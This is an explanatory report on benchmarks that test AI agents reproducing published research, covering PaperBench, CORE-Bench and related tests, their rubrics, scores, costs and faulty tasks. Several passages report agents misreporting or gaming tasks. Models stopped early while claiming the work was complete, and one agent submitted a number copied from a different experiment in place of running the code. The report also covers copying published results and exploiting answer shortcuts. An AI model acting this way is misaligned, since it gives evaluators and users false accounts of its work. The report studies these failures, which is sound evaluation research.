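# Benchmarks of AI agents reproducing research papers, and how they steer model development

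## What does it mean for an AI agent to reproduce a paper?

A reproduction benchmark tests whether an AI system, given a published scientific paper, can obtain the paper's results by running the experiments or calculations itself. Researchers have published such benchmarks since 2024. The early ones mostly covered machine learning and other work with public code, while later ones also cover physics, chemistry, astrophysics and the social sciences. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites about twenty benchmarks in which AI systems reproduce, reimplement, extend or audit published research. Developers use the scores to judge how much research work their systems could take over, and public scores also give them a target for improvement.

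### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

The system under test is an AI agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. The model takes in text, produces text and then stops, so it cannot open a file or install a program by itself. The software gives the model instructions, lists the tools it may use (typically a command line, a code editor and a browser), executes the commands it writes, returns the output to it and lets it continue, often for hours. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines scaffolding as the instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness as the loop that runs the model. Common usage is looser, and this report uses "scaffold" for both.

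Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the results. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* reports that accuracy on the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench more than doubled after the Princeton group behind the benchmark spent a few person-days adapting a general-purpose scaffold to its tasks.

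A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, which makes it possible to compare different agents or generations of the same agent. Many benchmarks for scientific work test one skill at a time, such as writing a function, fixing a bug or answering a physics question. In an end-to-end reproduction, the agent has to read the paper, work out which experiment supports the claim, set up the software, write the code or repair what exists, run the experiments within a limit on time or computing power, and compare its results with the published ones. In *PRBench*, a physics benchmark, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of separate skills cannot distinguish an agent that can only interpret a paper from one that can also carry out the work it describes.

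Mistakes in one step also affect later steps. A simulation can run without an error despite a wrong sign in a formula, and the agent will find the mistake only if it checks the results, perhaps hours later, and sees that a curve has the wrong height. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026), which covers fields from antenna design to chemistry, warns that a simulation can run to the end, produce plausible numbers and still represent the wrong physical system.

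### Three routes to a result

Suppose a paper presents a new way of training a neural network to recognise bird species from sound recordings. On a public collection of recordings, the network trained this way identifies the right species 84.2% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the same network trained in the usual way.

Suppose the authors posted their code and data online. Rerunning means using those materials to obtain the 84.2%. The agent downloads the code and tries to install the libraries it needs. The instructions name an audio library but not its version, and the program crashes because the current version no longer has a function the code uses. The agent installs an older version, works out which of eleven scripts produced the number in the paper, runs it and finds the accuracy in the logs. It gets 84.0%. Training involves random choices, so a gap that small probably means nothing.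 Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *CORE-Bench*, a test of rerunning, by running each paper's code three times and accepting any answer within the range predicted from those runs.

Rebuilding means getting the paper's result with new code written from its description. Without the original code, the agent can still use the public recordings, but it has to write the network, the training procedure and the scoring. The paper says that the authors tuned the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the network) but doesn't give the value, so the agent guesses one and gets an accuracy of 79%.

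This shortfall is harder to diagnose than anything in the rerun, because it could come from a bug, a bad guess at the learning rate, a different split of the recordings into training and test sets, or a lucky result in the original paper. Telling these apart takes more experiments. For example, the agent could train the network in the usual way and check whether it gets the 81.0%. If that figure also comes out five points low, the fault probably lies in the data preparation or the scoring, which both versions share, rather than in the new training method.

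Replication with new data tests whether the claim holds beyond the original recordings. The agent has to find or collect new recordings, say from another continent, train the network both ways on them and compare the results. The claim holds up if the new method still wins by more than chance would explain, even if its score is far from 84.2%, since other birds may be easier or harder to tell apart. A rigorous, well-reported study can fail to replicate, according to the US National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), and one failure does not refute it.

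So an agent that finds no advantage may have done its job perfectly, which complicates grading. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tried to replicate. In 19 cases, the new data did not meet the criteria the teams had set in advance. The agent's verdict counts as right when it agrees with the human team's.

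### Two words with several meanings

Readers can't tell from the words "reproduce" and "replicate" which approach a paper means, because organizations define them differently. The National Academies use "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from new data. Neither term covers rebuilding, which uses the old data with new code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to computing papers whose results others have confirmed, would call a rebuilt result "replicated", at least if the second team made all its materials itself. Before 2020 it would have called the result "reproduced". ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society had swapped the two definitions to match other sciences.

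Belz, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, complained of "a bewildering range of closely related terms", and the benchmarks have added to the confusion. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) use "replicate" throughout *PaperBench*, OpenAI's test of rebuilding machine-learning papers, while Nguyen and colleagues file the same benchmark under "reproducibility". *ReplicationBench* (2025) has agents "replicate" astrophysics papers by redoing the original analyses. From here on, this report uses "reproduction" for all three routes and "rerunning", "rebuilding" and "replication with new data" for the individual ones, whichever word a source uses.

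Benchmarks are easier to tell apart by what the agent receives at the start than by the terms they use. The table includes one related benchmark that fits none of the three routes. *ResearchClawBench* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) hides the target paper and tests whether an agent can reach comparable findings from the raw data.

| Benchmark | Field | What the agent receives | Route |
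|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, by Siegel and colleagues | Computer science, social science, medicine | The authors' code and data; at the hardest level, written instructions but no recipe for the software environment | Rerunning |
| RECLAIM, by Salunkhe and colleagues | Machine learning | The paper and whatever its authors released | Rerunning or rebuilding, depending on the paper |
| PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues | Machine learning | The paper and clarifications from its authors; their code is off limits | Rebuilding |
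| PRBench, by Qiu and colleagues | Physics | The paper and a task instruction | Rebuilding |
| *PaperBenchX* | Electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials, biology, robotics | The paper, a task specification and working scientific software | Rebuilding |
| *ReplicationBench* | Astrophysics | Tasks that together make up one paper | Mainly rebuilding |
| ReplicatorBench, by Nguyen and colleagues | Social and behavioural sciences | The paper and one claim from it; the agent has to search for new data | Replication with new data |
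| *ResearchClawBench* | Ten scientific domains | Related literature and raw data, without the target paper | None (rediscovery) |

### People find it hard too

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) reports Edward Raff's attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. Many of the failures were due to missing steps and unstated settings. His longest attempt lasted four and a half years. Help from the authors seems to have mattered a great deal. When he wrote to authors for help, he succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who reply may also write more careful papers, which could explain some of that gap. Still, it suggests that papers leave out much of the information needed to reproduce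 an experiment.

The 63.5% comes from one person's work on papers close to his speciality, and Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think it is probably too high for machine learning as a whole. They tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with public code and data, and five of the fifteen with only public data. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to explain by chance alone.

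Surprisingly, problems with the data did more damage than missing parameter settings. Of the 22 papers they attempted to reproduce, 12 described the implementation ambiguously and six left out parameter settings. About two thirds of those six were still reproduced at least in part. In five cases, the dataset online did not match the one the paper described, and all five attempts failed.

Attempts to reproduce a paper can fail even with the original code. Siegel and colleagues found that volunteers in a 2022 challenge to reproduce machine-learning papers fully reproduced 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data. The usual causes of failure are unrecorded library versions, old libraries that don't run on new hardware, different operating systems, and results that vary from run to run.

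If skilled people fail on a third of papers, the highest achievable score on a benchmark of randomly chosen papers is below 100%, by an unknown amount. Benchmark designers have dealt with this in different ways. Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they had run successfully. Starace and colleagues asked the original authors to clear up ambiguities and gave the answers to the agent. For PRBench and *PaperBenchX*, experts first reproduced every target result themselves. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the released materials were accessible but otherwise left papers as they were, because they wanted to measure the effect of what authors release. Some of an agent's failures on their benchmark may therefore be due to problems with the paper.

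### Why test designers like the task

Reproduction is attractive as a test because the grader can compare the agent's numbers with the published ones. Original research has no such answer key, so someone has to judge it, and automated judges are not yet reliable at this. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models gave AI-written papers 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In a reproduction, even an agent that knows the published numbers still has to work out parts of the method, because the paper leaves them out.

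An agent that is given the paper can copy its results instead of reproducing them. To guard against this, Starace and colleagues and *PaperBenchX* rerun the submitted code in a clean environment and give credit for a result only if that run produces it.

The work is also long and close to what researchers do. Starace and colleagues estimate that each paper in their benchmark would take a human expert at least several days, and *PaperBenchX* allows agents between 4 and 72 hours per task. An agent therefore has to budget its time and catch its own mistakes, which a short coding exercise hardly tests. It also has to follow somebody else's method, whereas benchmarks built on data-science competitions reward any approach that scores well. Siegel and colleagues note that authors could use such agents to check their work before publication, and editors could use them to check submissions. They also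 regard reproducing existing work as a necessary step towards agents that can do their own research.

Scientists also keep publishing papers that can supply new benchmark tasks. These are needed because benchmarks become less useful once agents solve nearly everything in them or the answers end up in the training data of new models. Salunkhe and colleagues started from 3,414 papers accepted at one machine-learning conference, NeurIPS 2025, and designed their benchmark so that others can rebuild it from new conferences every year.

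Turning a paper into a fair task is the laborious part. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each grading scheme in PaperBench, working with one of the original paper's authors, and the experts behind *PaperBenchX* spent about ten hours on each task. Salunkhe and colleagues reduce this work by having an AI agent screen candidate papers, so people check only the shortlisted ones.

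## How does a test of rebuilding papers from scratch work?

PaperBench is a useful example because much of the later work on rebuilding papers borrows its papers and grading. Starace and colleagues released it at OpenAI on April 2, 2025, and other groups were still publishing new scores on it in November 2026. The agent gets a machine-learning paper and must write a program that runs its experiments. The graders run that program on a clean machine. A language model then checks the code and its output against a long list of requirements that the agent never saw.

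### Choosing the papers

The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. All were Spotlight or Oral papers, which are accepted papers chosen for special recognition. They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and probabilistic methods.

Starace and colleagues had a language model filter the candidates, then read a random selection of the remaining papers themselves. They excluded papers that were purely theoretical, needed several machines, depended on closed models such as GPT-4, or required people to label data or take part in a study. They also wanted one of each paper's original authors to help with its grading scheme, and 20 of the 42 authors they approached agreed. A random sample of machine-learning research would probably be harder to reproduce than the selected papers, which were highly rated,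 had experiments that fit on one computer, and had authors willing to answer questions.

### What the agent gets and what it hands in

The agent starts with the paper, a page of instructions, and an addendum that contains the author's clarifications and marks some parts of the paper as out of scope. Experiments that appear only in the paper's appendix don't count. In OpenAI's own runs, the agent had internet access, one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU), and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case an experiment needed them. OpenAI stopped each run after 12 hours, but the benchmark's rules don't limit time or computing power. They only encourage people to report what they used, so two groups' scores may come from very different amounts of work.

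The agent may look things up online, but it may not open the authors' code or anyone else's reproduction of the paper. Each paper has a blacklist of these pages. A program searches the agent's logs for blacklisted addresses, and a person checks any matches. A run that broke the rule scores zero, which happened to 10 of 646 runs. The ban can't cover code that a model memorized during training. Starace and colleagues thought memorization was unlikely to matter for the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent, but expected that it might matter for later models.

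The agent must produce a folder of code containing a file called reproduce.sh. This is a shell script, a list of commands that the computer runs in order. It should install whatever the code needs, run the experiments and save the results.

The instructions illustrate this with a toy paper whose only finding is that a Python program counted three r's in "strawberry". A good submission contains a few lines of Python that count the letter, and a reproduce.sh that installs Python, runs those lines and saves the answer in a file. The submission earns separate credit for having correct counting code, for running it through the script, and for saving the number 3 in the file. Graders look for the same three things in submissions that reproduce real papers.

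### The clean run

When the agent has finished, the graders copy its folder to a new virtual machine with an A10 GPU and run reproduce.sh there. They use a new machine because the agent's code may depend on libraries it installed by hand or settings it changed on the original one. The UK government's version of Starace and colleagues' benchmark at first ran the script on the agent's machine, and its documentation warned that leftover packages, settings and files could affect the results. A later version added the run on a new machine.

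The clean run also guards against copied results. An output file counts as evidence only if the script created or changed it during that run. An agent could still get around this by writing a script that prints the published numbers. *PaperBenchX* also blocks outbound network connections during its clean run, so the code can't download anything.

Starace and colleagues allowed the agents' scripts up to 12 hours on the clean machine, but the scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. That is very little time to train and compare several neural networks, which suggests that most scripts either crashed early or attempted only a small part of the paper.

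### The rubric

Few attempts come close to reproducing a whole paper, so a single pass or fail would give nearly every agent the same grade. Starace and colleagues instead break each paper down into a tree of requirements. The top of the tree is the claim that the agent reproduced the paper. The claim splits into the main parts of the job, and those split into smaller and smaller parts, until a grader can check each requirement individually. The grader gives each of these final requirements, called leaves, a 1 or a 0.

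One of the papers, for example, proposes functional reward encoding, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One large branch of the paper's rubric covers the methods that the agent has to implement. That branch leads to the network's architecture, then to the network's encoder, and finally to a leaf about how the encoder treats a reward. The encoder should scale the reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down to a whole number. An agent that used 64 steps instead of 32 would presumably fail this leaf but could still pass the neighbouring ones.

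Two engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues and the paper's author then corrected it. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check any of the smallest ones, called leaves, in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per rubric. Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent so that it has to judge from the paper which experiments matter, instead of working through the leaves as a checklist.

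There are three types of leaf, and the judge, a language model that decides whether each leaf passes, gets different files for each type.

| Leaf type | What the judge decides | Main evidence | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Whether the code contains a correct implementation of the requirement | Source code and reproduce.sh | 3,674 |
| Execution | Whether running reproduce.sh carried out the step | Source code, reproduce.sh and the log of the clean run | 4,076 |
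| Result match | Whether the outcome agrees with the paper's | reproduce.sh, the log and the files that the clean run produced | 566 |

The rubric for a paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update shows how these leaves differ. One code leaf requires code that collects a particular model's answers on a test set and marks them. An execution leaf requires that the script evaluated one of the forecasting methods on every combination of model, dataset and training setup in one of the paper's tables, and recorded the scores. A result leaf requires that those scores fall, on average, when the agent removes one component of the method, but it doesn't specify by how much. According to the agents' instructions, graders likewise look for the paper's general trends and allow a reasonable margin of error.

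Only about 7% of the leaves concern results. Starace and colleagues concede that a rubric could consist entirely of result leaves, since reproducing a paper means matching its results. They added the other types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. Code leaves alone would also be enough if graders could be sure that code was correct without running it, because fully correct code gives the right results when run. Nobody can be sure of that with code this complex.

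The total of 8,316 graded requirements makes the benchmark look larger than it is, because requirements for the same paper tend to pass or fail together. A submission without a reproduce.sh, for instance, fails every execution and result requirement. Starace and colleagues cite the total in response to the objection that 20 papers are few. The requirements are also spread very unevenly, with almost a quarter belonging to a single paper about neural networks that solve physics equations. That paper counts for one twentieth of the final score, like any other.

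### How the score adds up

Every item in the tree has a weight, which reflects its importance compared with the other items under the same heading. It doesn't reflect difficulty. The score of a heading is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here each s is the score of one item below the heading, and each w is that item's weight. The calculation starts at the leaves and works up to the top, where it gives the paper's score. The benchmark's headline score is the average of these scores over the 20 papers.

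Suppose the paper about bird recordings makes two contributions. Contribution A, the new training method, has a weight of 2. Contribution B, a test of how well the method copes with background noise, has a weight of 1. Each contribution has three equally weighted leaves, one of each type. The agent writes correct code for both contributions. The script trains the network, but the accuracy is 79% instead of 84.2%, and the script then crashes before the noise test.

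| | Weight | Code | Execution | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Contribution B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The score for the paper is (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 3 = 5/9, or 55.6%. The agent gets this score without matching any results. If the judge marks only the code leaves, both contributions score 1 and the same submission gets 100%.

A leaf's effect on the final score is the product of its shares at each level. The result leaf of contribution A is worth 2/3 × 1/3, or 22.2 percentage points, and each leaf of contribution B is worth 11.1. If the agent had found out why its accuracy was too low, its score would have risen to 77.8%. If it had left out reproduce.sh, it would have kept only the 33.3% for its code.

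Very different submissions can also get the same score. An agent that reproduces contribution A completely and doesn't attempt contribution B gets 66.7%, and so does an agent that writes and runs the code for both but gets every result wrong. A researcher who wanted to know whether the training method works would much prefer the first submission, but would need the scores for each type of leaf to tell the two apart.

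### The scores of 2025

Starace and colleagues ran six models three times on each paper. They used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, which lets a model use its tools until it decides to stop or the 12 hours are up. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) scored highest at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.0%, GPT-4o 4.1%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.2% and o3-mini 2.6%. Developers have long since replaced all six models.

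In the logs, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, stating either that the work was complete or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. Most models justified stopping by writing that they had been told to make only a partial reproduction. The instructions mention partial credit and setting priorities, which may have encouraged this reading, but they also require the agent to continue until it has reproduced all the core contributions.

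Starace and colleagues built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent. It removes the tool that let models end the task in BasicAgent, and at every turn it asks the model only for the next step. The score of o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and that of o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The two leading models, o1 and Claude, swapped places although only the scaffold was different. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if they had changed BasicAgent only by removing the tool for ending the task.

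Agents now follow instructions about time better than they used to, but results vary by model. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told newer agents to work for a set period on 222 tasks, three of them from PaperBench. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early in 89% of its runs with the longest requested times.

The scores by leaf type show where the points came from in 2025. Each figure is the weighted percentage of leaves that passed.

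| Model and scaffold | Full score | Code | Execution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

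Agents earned nearly all their credit for code. Given 12 hours, o1 matched essentially no results in either scaffold, so its 24.4% score shows that it can write plausible parts of a paper's software but is very little evidence that it can obtain the paper's findings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 35.4% of the code leaves and less than 2% of the rest, yet scored 21.0% overall. This suggests that code carries somewhat more than half of the rubrics' weight on average, although code leaves make up 44% of the total.

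Partial credit looks generous, but it is better for comparing models than scoring result leaves alone. If only result leaves had counted, every agent in the table would have scored between 0% and 1.4%, too narrow a range to tell o1 from a much weaker model.

Scores on the same paper also varied widely between attempts. Using IterativeAgent, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at one paper. Averaging over 20 papers evens out much of this variation, and Starace and colleagues recommend running each paper several times.

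### People against o1

To find out what a good score would be, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning and had passed a technical test. They covered four of the 20 papers, with three independent attempts at each, and took on the papers they felt most confident about. They had the same materials and blacklist as the agents, and most had the same type of GPU. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the baseline measures people working with the tools of the time.

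The participants worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, the organizers graded the three attempts at each paper, and only the best one continued. Time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended counted as working time. One of the four remaining attempts ended after 24 hours, leaving three papers for the full comparison. The best human attempts averaged 41.4% on these papers after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

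The o1 figure of 26.6% most likely comes from a 36-hour run, since o1's ordinary 12-hour runs in IterativeAgent averaged 20.0% on the same three papers. The comparison favours the humans because it compares the best of three people with a typical o1 run. Taking the best of o1's three 12-hour runs on each paper would raise its average to 25.6%. A similar gain on top of 26.6% would narrow the gap considerably but not close it. With so few papers and people, the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much.

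Starace and colleagues graded snapshots of the work at intervals. o1 was ahead at the start, but its score hardly moved after the first hour, while the human scores rose slowly and overtook it after about 24 hours. People may have started slowly because they had to read and digest the paper first. A language model takes in the paper within moments and can write thousands of words of code in the time a person needs to read the introduction.

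The rubric's weighting probably added to o1's early lead. Code earns more than half of the credit, so a quick first draft of everything collects many points before any of it works. The remaining points depend on running that draft, noticing that a number looks wrong, finding the cause and trying again, and o1 made little progress at this. Extending its time from 12 to 36 hours did not change its code score, and raised its execution score by about three points and its results score by a little over one. Starace and colleagues conclude that the model could write code fast but failed to plan how to improve it.

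The full task is hard even for human specialists. After 48 hours, their best attempts matched only 8.9% of the results by weight. A score of 100% would mean reproducing everything in the paper's main text that the rubric covers, and nobody in the study came near that in the time available.

### What it costs

A 12-hour run of o1 in IterativeAgent cost about $400 per paper in model fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading with o3-mini as the judge added $66 per paper. Repeated runs are recommended, and running and grading everything three times would have cost about $28,000. Starace and colleagues estimated that human grading would cost $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour, and accepted some loss of accuracy by using the model instead to save money.

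Running an agent has become much cheaper since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and scaffold that cost between $4.90 and $54.90 per paper. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, November 2026) reported a cost of $7.91 per paper, with a full score of 29.87%. In its scaffold, a strong model turns the paper into a detailed specification, and cheaper models do most of the coding.

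Grading has not become cheaper at the same rate. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Chen and colleagues paid about $832 to grade one set of 20 papers. At $42 per paper, grading cost more than running the agent did for six of the seven agents they tested. Grading some agents with a cheaper judge and others with a better one would save money but spoil the comparison, so the documentation for the UK government's version of Starace and colleagues' test tells users to use a single judge.

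### Code-Dev, the cheaper version

Because of these costs, Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which uses the same papers but grades only the code leaves and skips the clean run. The agent no longer needs a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. Starace and colleagues expected agents to need only half the time without experiments to run, which would cut the cost of running o1 on all 20 papers to about $4,000.

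The judge in Code-Dev reads the submission without running it. According to *DeepCode* (2025), it checks whether the code is valid, the submission lists the libraries it needs, the files are sensibly organized and the algorithms follow the paper. A program that would crash on its first line of data can still get full marks if the judge overlooks the mistake. In the bird recordings example, Code-Dev would give the agent 100%, although half of its work never ran and the other half produced the wrong number.

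With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, the cheaper version, and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two versions, and describe Code-Dev as a noisy first indication of how an agent would do on the full benchmark. Many groups have nevertheless adopted Code-Dev as their main test. *ReproAgent* (2026), a scaffold for turning papers into code, uses the average Code-Dev score over the 20 papers as its primary measure.

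*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) trims the test further, using a small preset selection of the Code-Dev papers and stopping BasicAgent and IterativeAgent after one hour because they had improved little beyond that point in OpenAI's tests. This limit was reasonable for models that stalled the way o1 did, but a newer model that could keep improving its code for ten hours would be scored only on its first hour of work.

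## Can agents rerun the authors' own code?

Agents could rarely rerun authors' code in 2024, but by mid-2026 they nearly always could, at least when the code was well packaged. The main evidence comes from CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues at Princeton University released in September 2024. After agents became good at the benchmark, the Princeton group discovered that about two thirds of its hardest tasks were faulty.

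### How CORE-Bench works

Checking whether a paper's code runs can take hours, so Siegel and colleagues took their tasks from Code Ocean, a website where most of that work was already done. Researchers publish "capsules" there, which bundle a paper's code and data with the software needed to run them. Siegel and colleagues chose 90 of 5,090 capsules, half for developing agents and half for testing them. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and the code is in Python or R. Each capsule had to finish in under 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command, label its outputs clearly and give nearly the same results every time.

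Every paper appears at three levels of difficulty, with 45 test tasks per level. At the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile, a file used to build the right software environment. At the Hard level, it gets the code, the data and a README file with instructions, and has to install the software and work out which command to run.

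The agent shows that it has run the code by answering questions about the output. For example, it may have to report a neural network's accuracy after the tenth round of training, or read a correlation off a chart. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right.

The range that Siegel and colleagues accept around the results of their three runs is a 95% prediction interval, in which one further run should fall 95% of the time:

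mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is a constant that depends on n. With three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations to either side of the mean. This is a lenient range, but only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the others, s is zero and the interval is a single number, which later caused problems.

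The answer key comes from the code's output, not the paper. If a paper reports an accuracy of 84% but its code produces 80%, an agent passes by answering 80%.

### From 21% to 95%

The best agent of 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, the group's adapted version of the AutoGPT scaffold. It solved 60.0% of the Easy tasks, 57.8% of the Medium tasks and 21.5% of the Hard tasks. The same model solved 6.7% of the Hard tasks in unadapted AutoGPT. Agents often got stuck on installation, retrying the same library until they reached the limit of $4 in model fees per task. Raising the limit to $10 increased GPT-4o's score on the development papers only from 26% to 31%.

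By November 2025, the best Hard score in CORE-Agent, which the Princeton group had since rebuilt, was 51%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the company's own scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. Other Claude models changed by different amounts:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
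|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% |

Carlini also noticed that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported his group's check of those answers in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted on December 3, 2025. When all three reference runs had given exactly the same number, the grader rejected answers that differed from it only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The group marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks as correct. It also dropped one task because the code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. These changes left Opus 4.5 with only two failures in the remaining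 44 tasks and raised its score to 95.5%.

The scaffold accounts for about 36 points of the rise from 42%, and the regrading accounts for about 18. Princeton's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a manually checked score only for this agent. Other agents may have lost points to the same grading errors, so it is fairer to compare this agent's uncorrected 78% with the 62% scored by the runner-up, Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

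Kapoor was unsure why the scaffold mattered so much. He suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

### Faulty tasks and shortcuts

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then examined all 45 Hard tasks more closely in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They used language models to search the agents' logs, the step-by-step records of each run, for signs of problems, then checked by hand every task that an agent had failed or the models had flagged. Fifteen tasks contained errors that could make a good agent fail.

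| Error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading too strict | 7 | The agent reports an unrounded accuracy from a text file, but the answer key has the rounded figure from a chart |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The code needs a dataset that is no longer online |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question concerns accuracy on "a test dataset" without specifying which |
| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question is about the highest value on an axis, but the key has the lowest |

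In 20 tasks, the agent could take a shortcut because a file in the package contained the answer or made it trivial to work out. One question, for instance, was how many replies to a failed replication had defended the original study's methods. An agent could answer it by counting rows in a spreadsheet, without running any of the paper's code. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one of these faults.

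Weaker agents had not exposed these problems because they rarely got past earlier steps, such as installing a library, to the point where a wrong answer key would matter. Some faults became visible only when several good agents failed in the same place. In one case, the three reference runs had all given the same answer, but capable agents kept giving other answers without making any visible mistake. The researchers then ran the code twice more and found that its result varied.

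The regrading in December 2025 dealt only with errors, which lower scores, so shortcuts could still have inflated the 95.5%. To find out, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten, creating CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

### Scores after the repairs

Scores stayed high. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks, and several versions of OpenAI's agents solved 38, or 97.4%. The three models that Nadgir and colleagues tried in more than one scaffold scored as follows:

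| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex CLI, medium effort) | 84.6% (high effort) | 51.3% (medium effort) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |

Is the benchmark saturated? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the word for a benchmark whose top scores are near the ceiling and too close together to tell apart statistically. They compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and treat the gap as noise if

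s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

where n is the number of tasks. On the repaired benchmark, the gap is 2.6 percentage points and the limit is 12.4. This is a lenient test, since the usual formula for sampling error divides by n and not by its square root. The usual formula would lower the limit to about 5 points, which is still well above the gap.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the high scores depended on the choice of fields by assembling CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve agents, all running in OpenAI's Codex CLI with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, scored between 84.2% and 100%.

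Those scores are encouraging but may be slightly too high. The researchers dropped the last five tasks from this set after examining what Codex CLI agents had got wrong. The tasks may well have been faulty, but looking for faults mainly among failed tasks tends to remove tasks that lower the scores. With only 19 tasks left, each is worth more than five points, so the ranking of the twelve agents means little.

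### Why the scaffold matters so much

GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved 18 of them in at least one configuration of Codex CLI. One of the tasks was to run a program that trains a classifier. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and it submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex CLI, the program crashed because a file path was too long for the operating system. GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and ran the program to the end.

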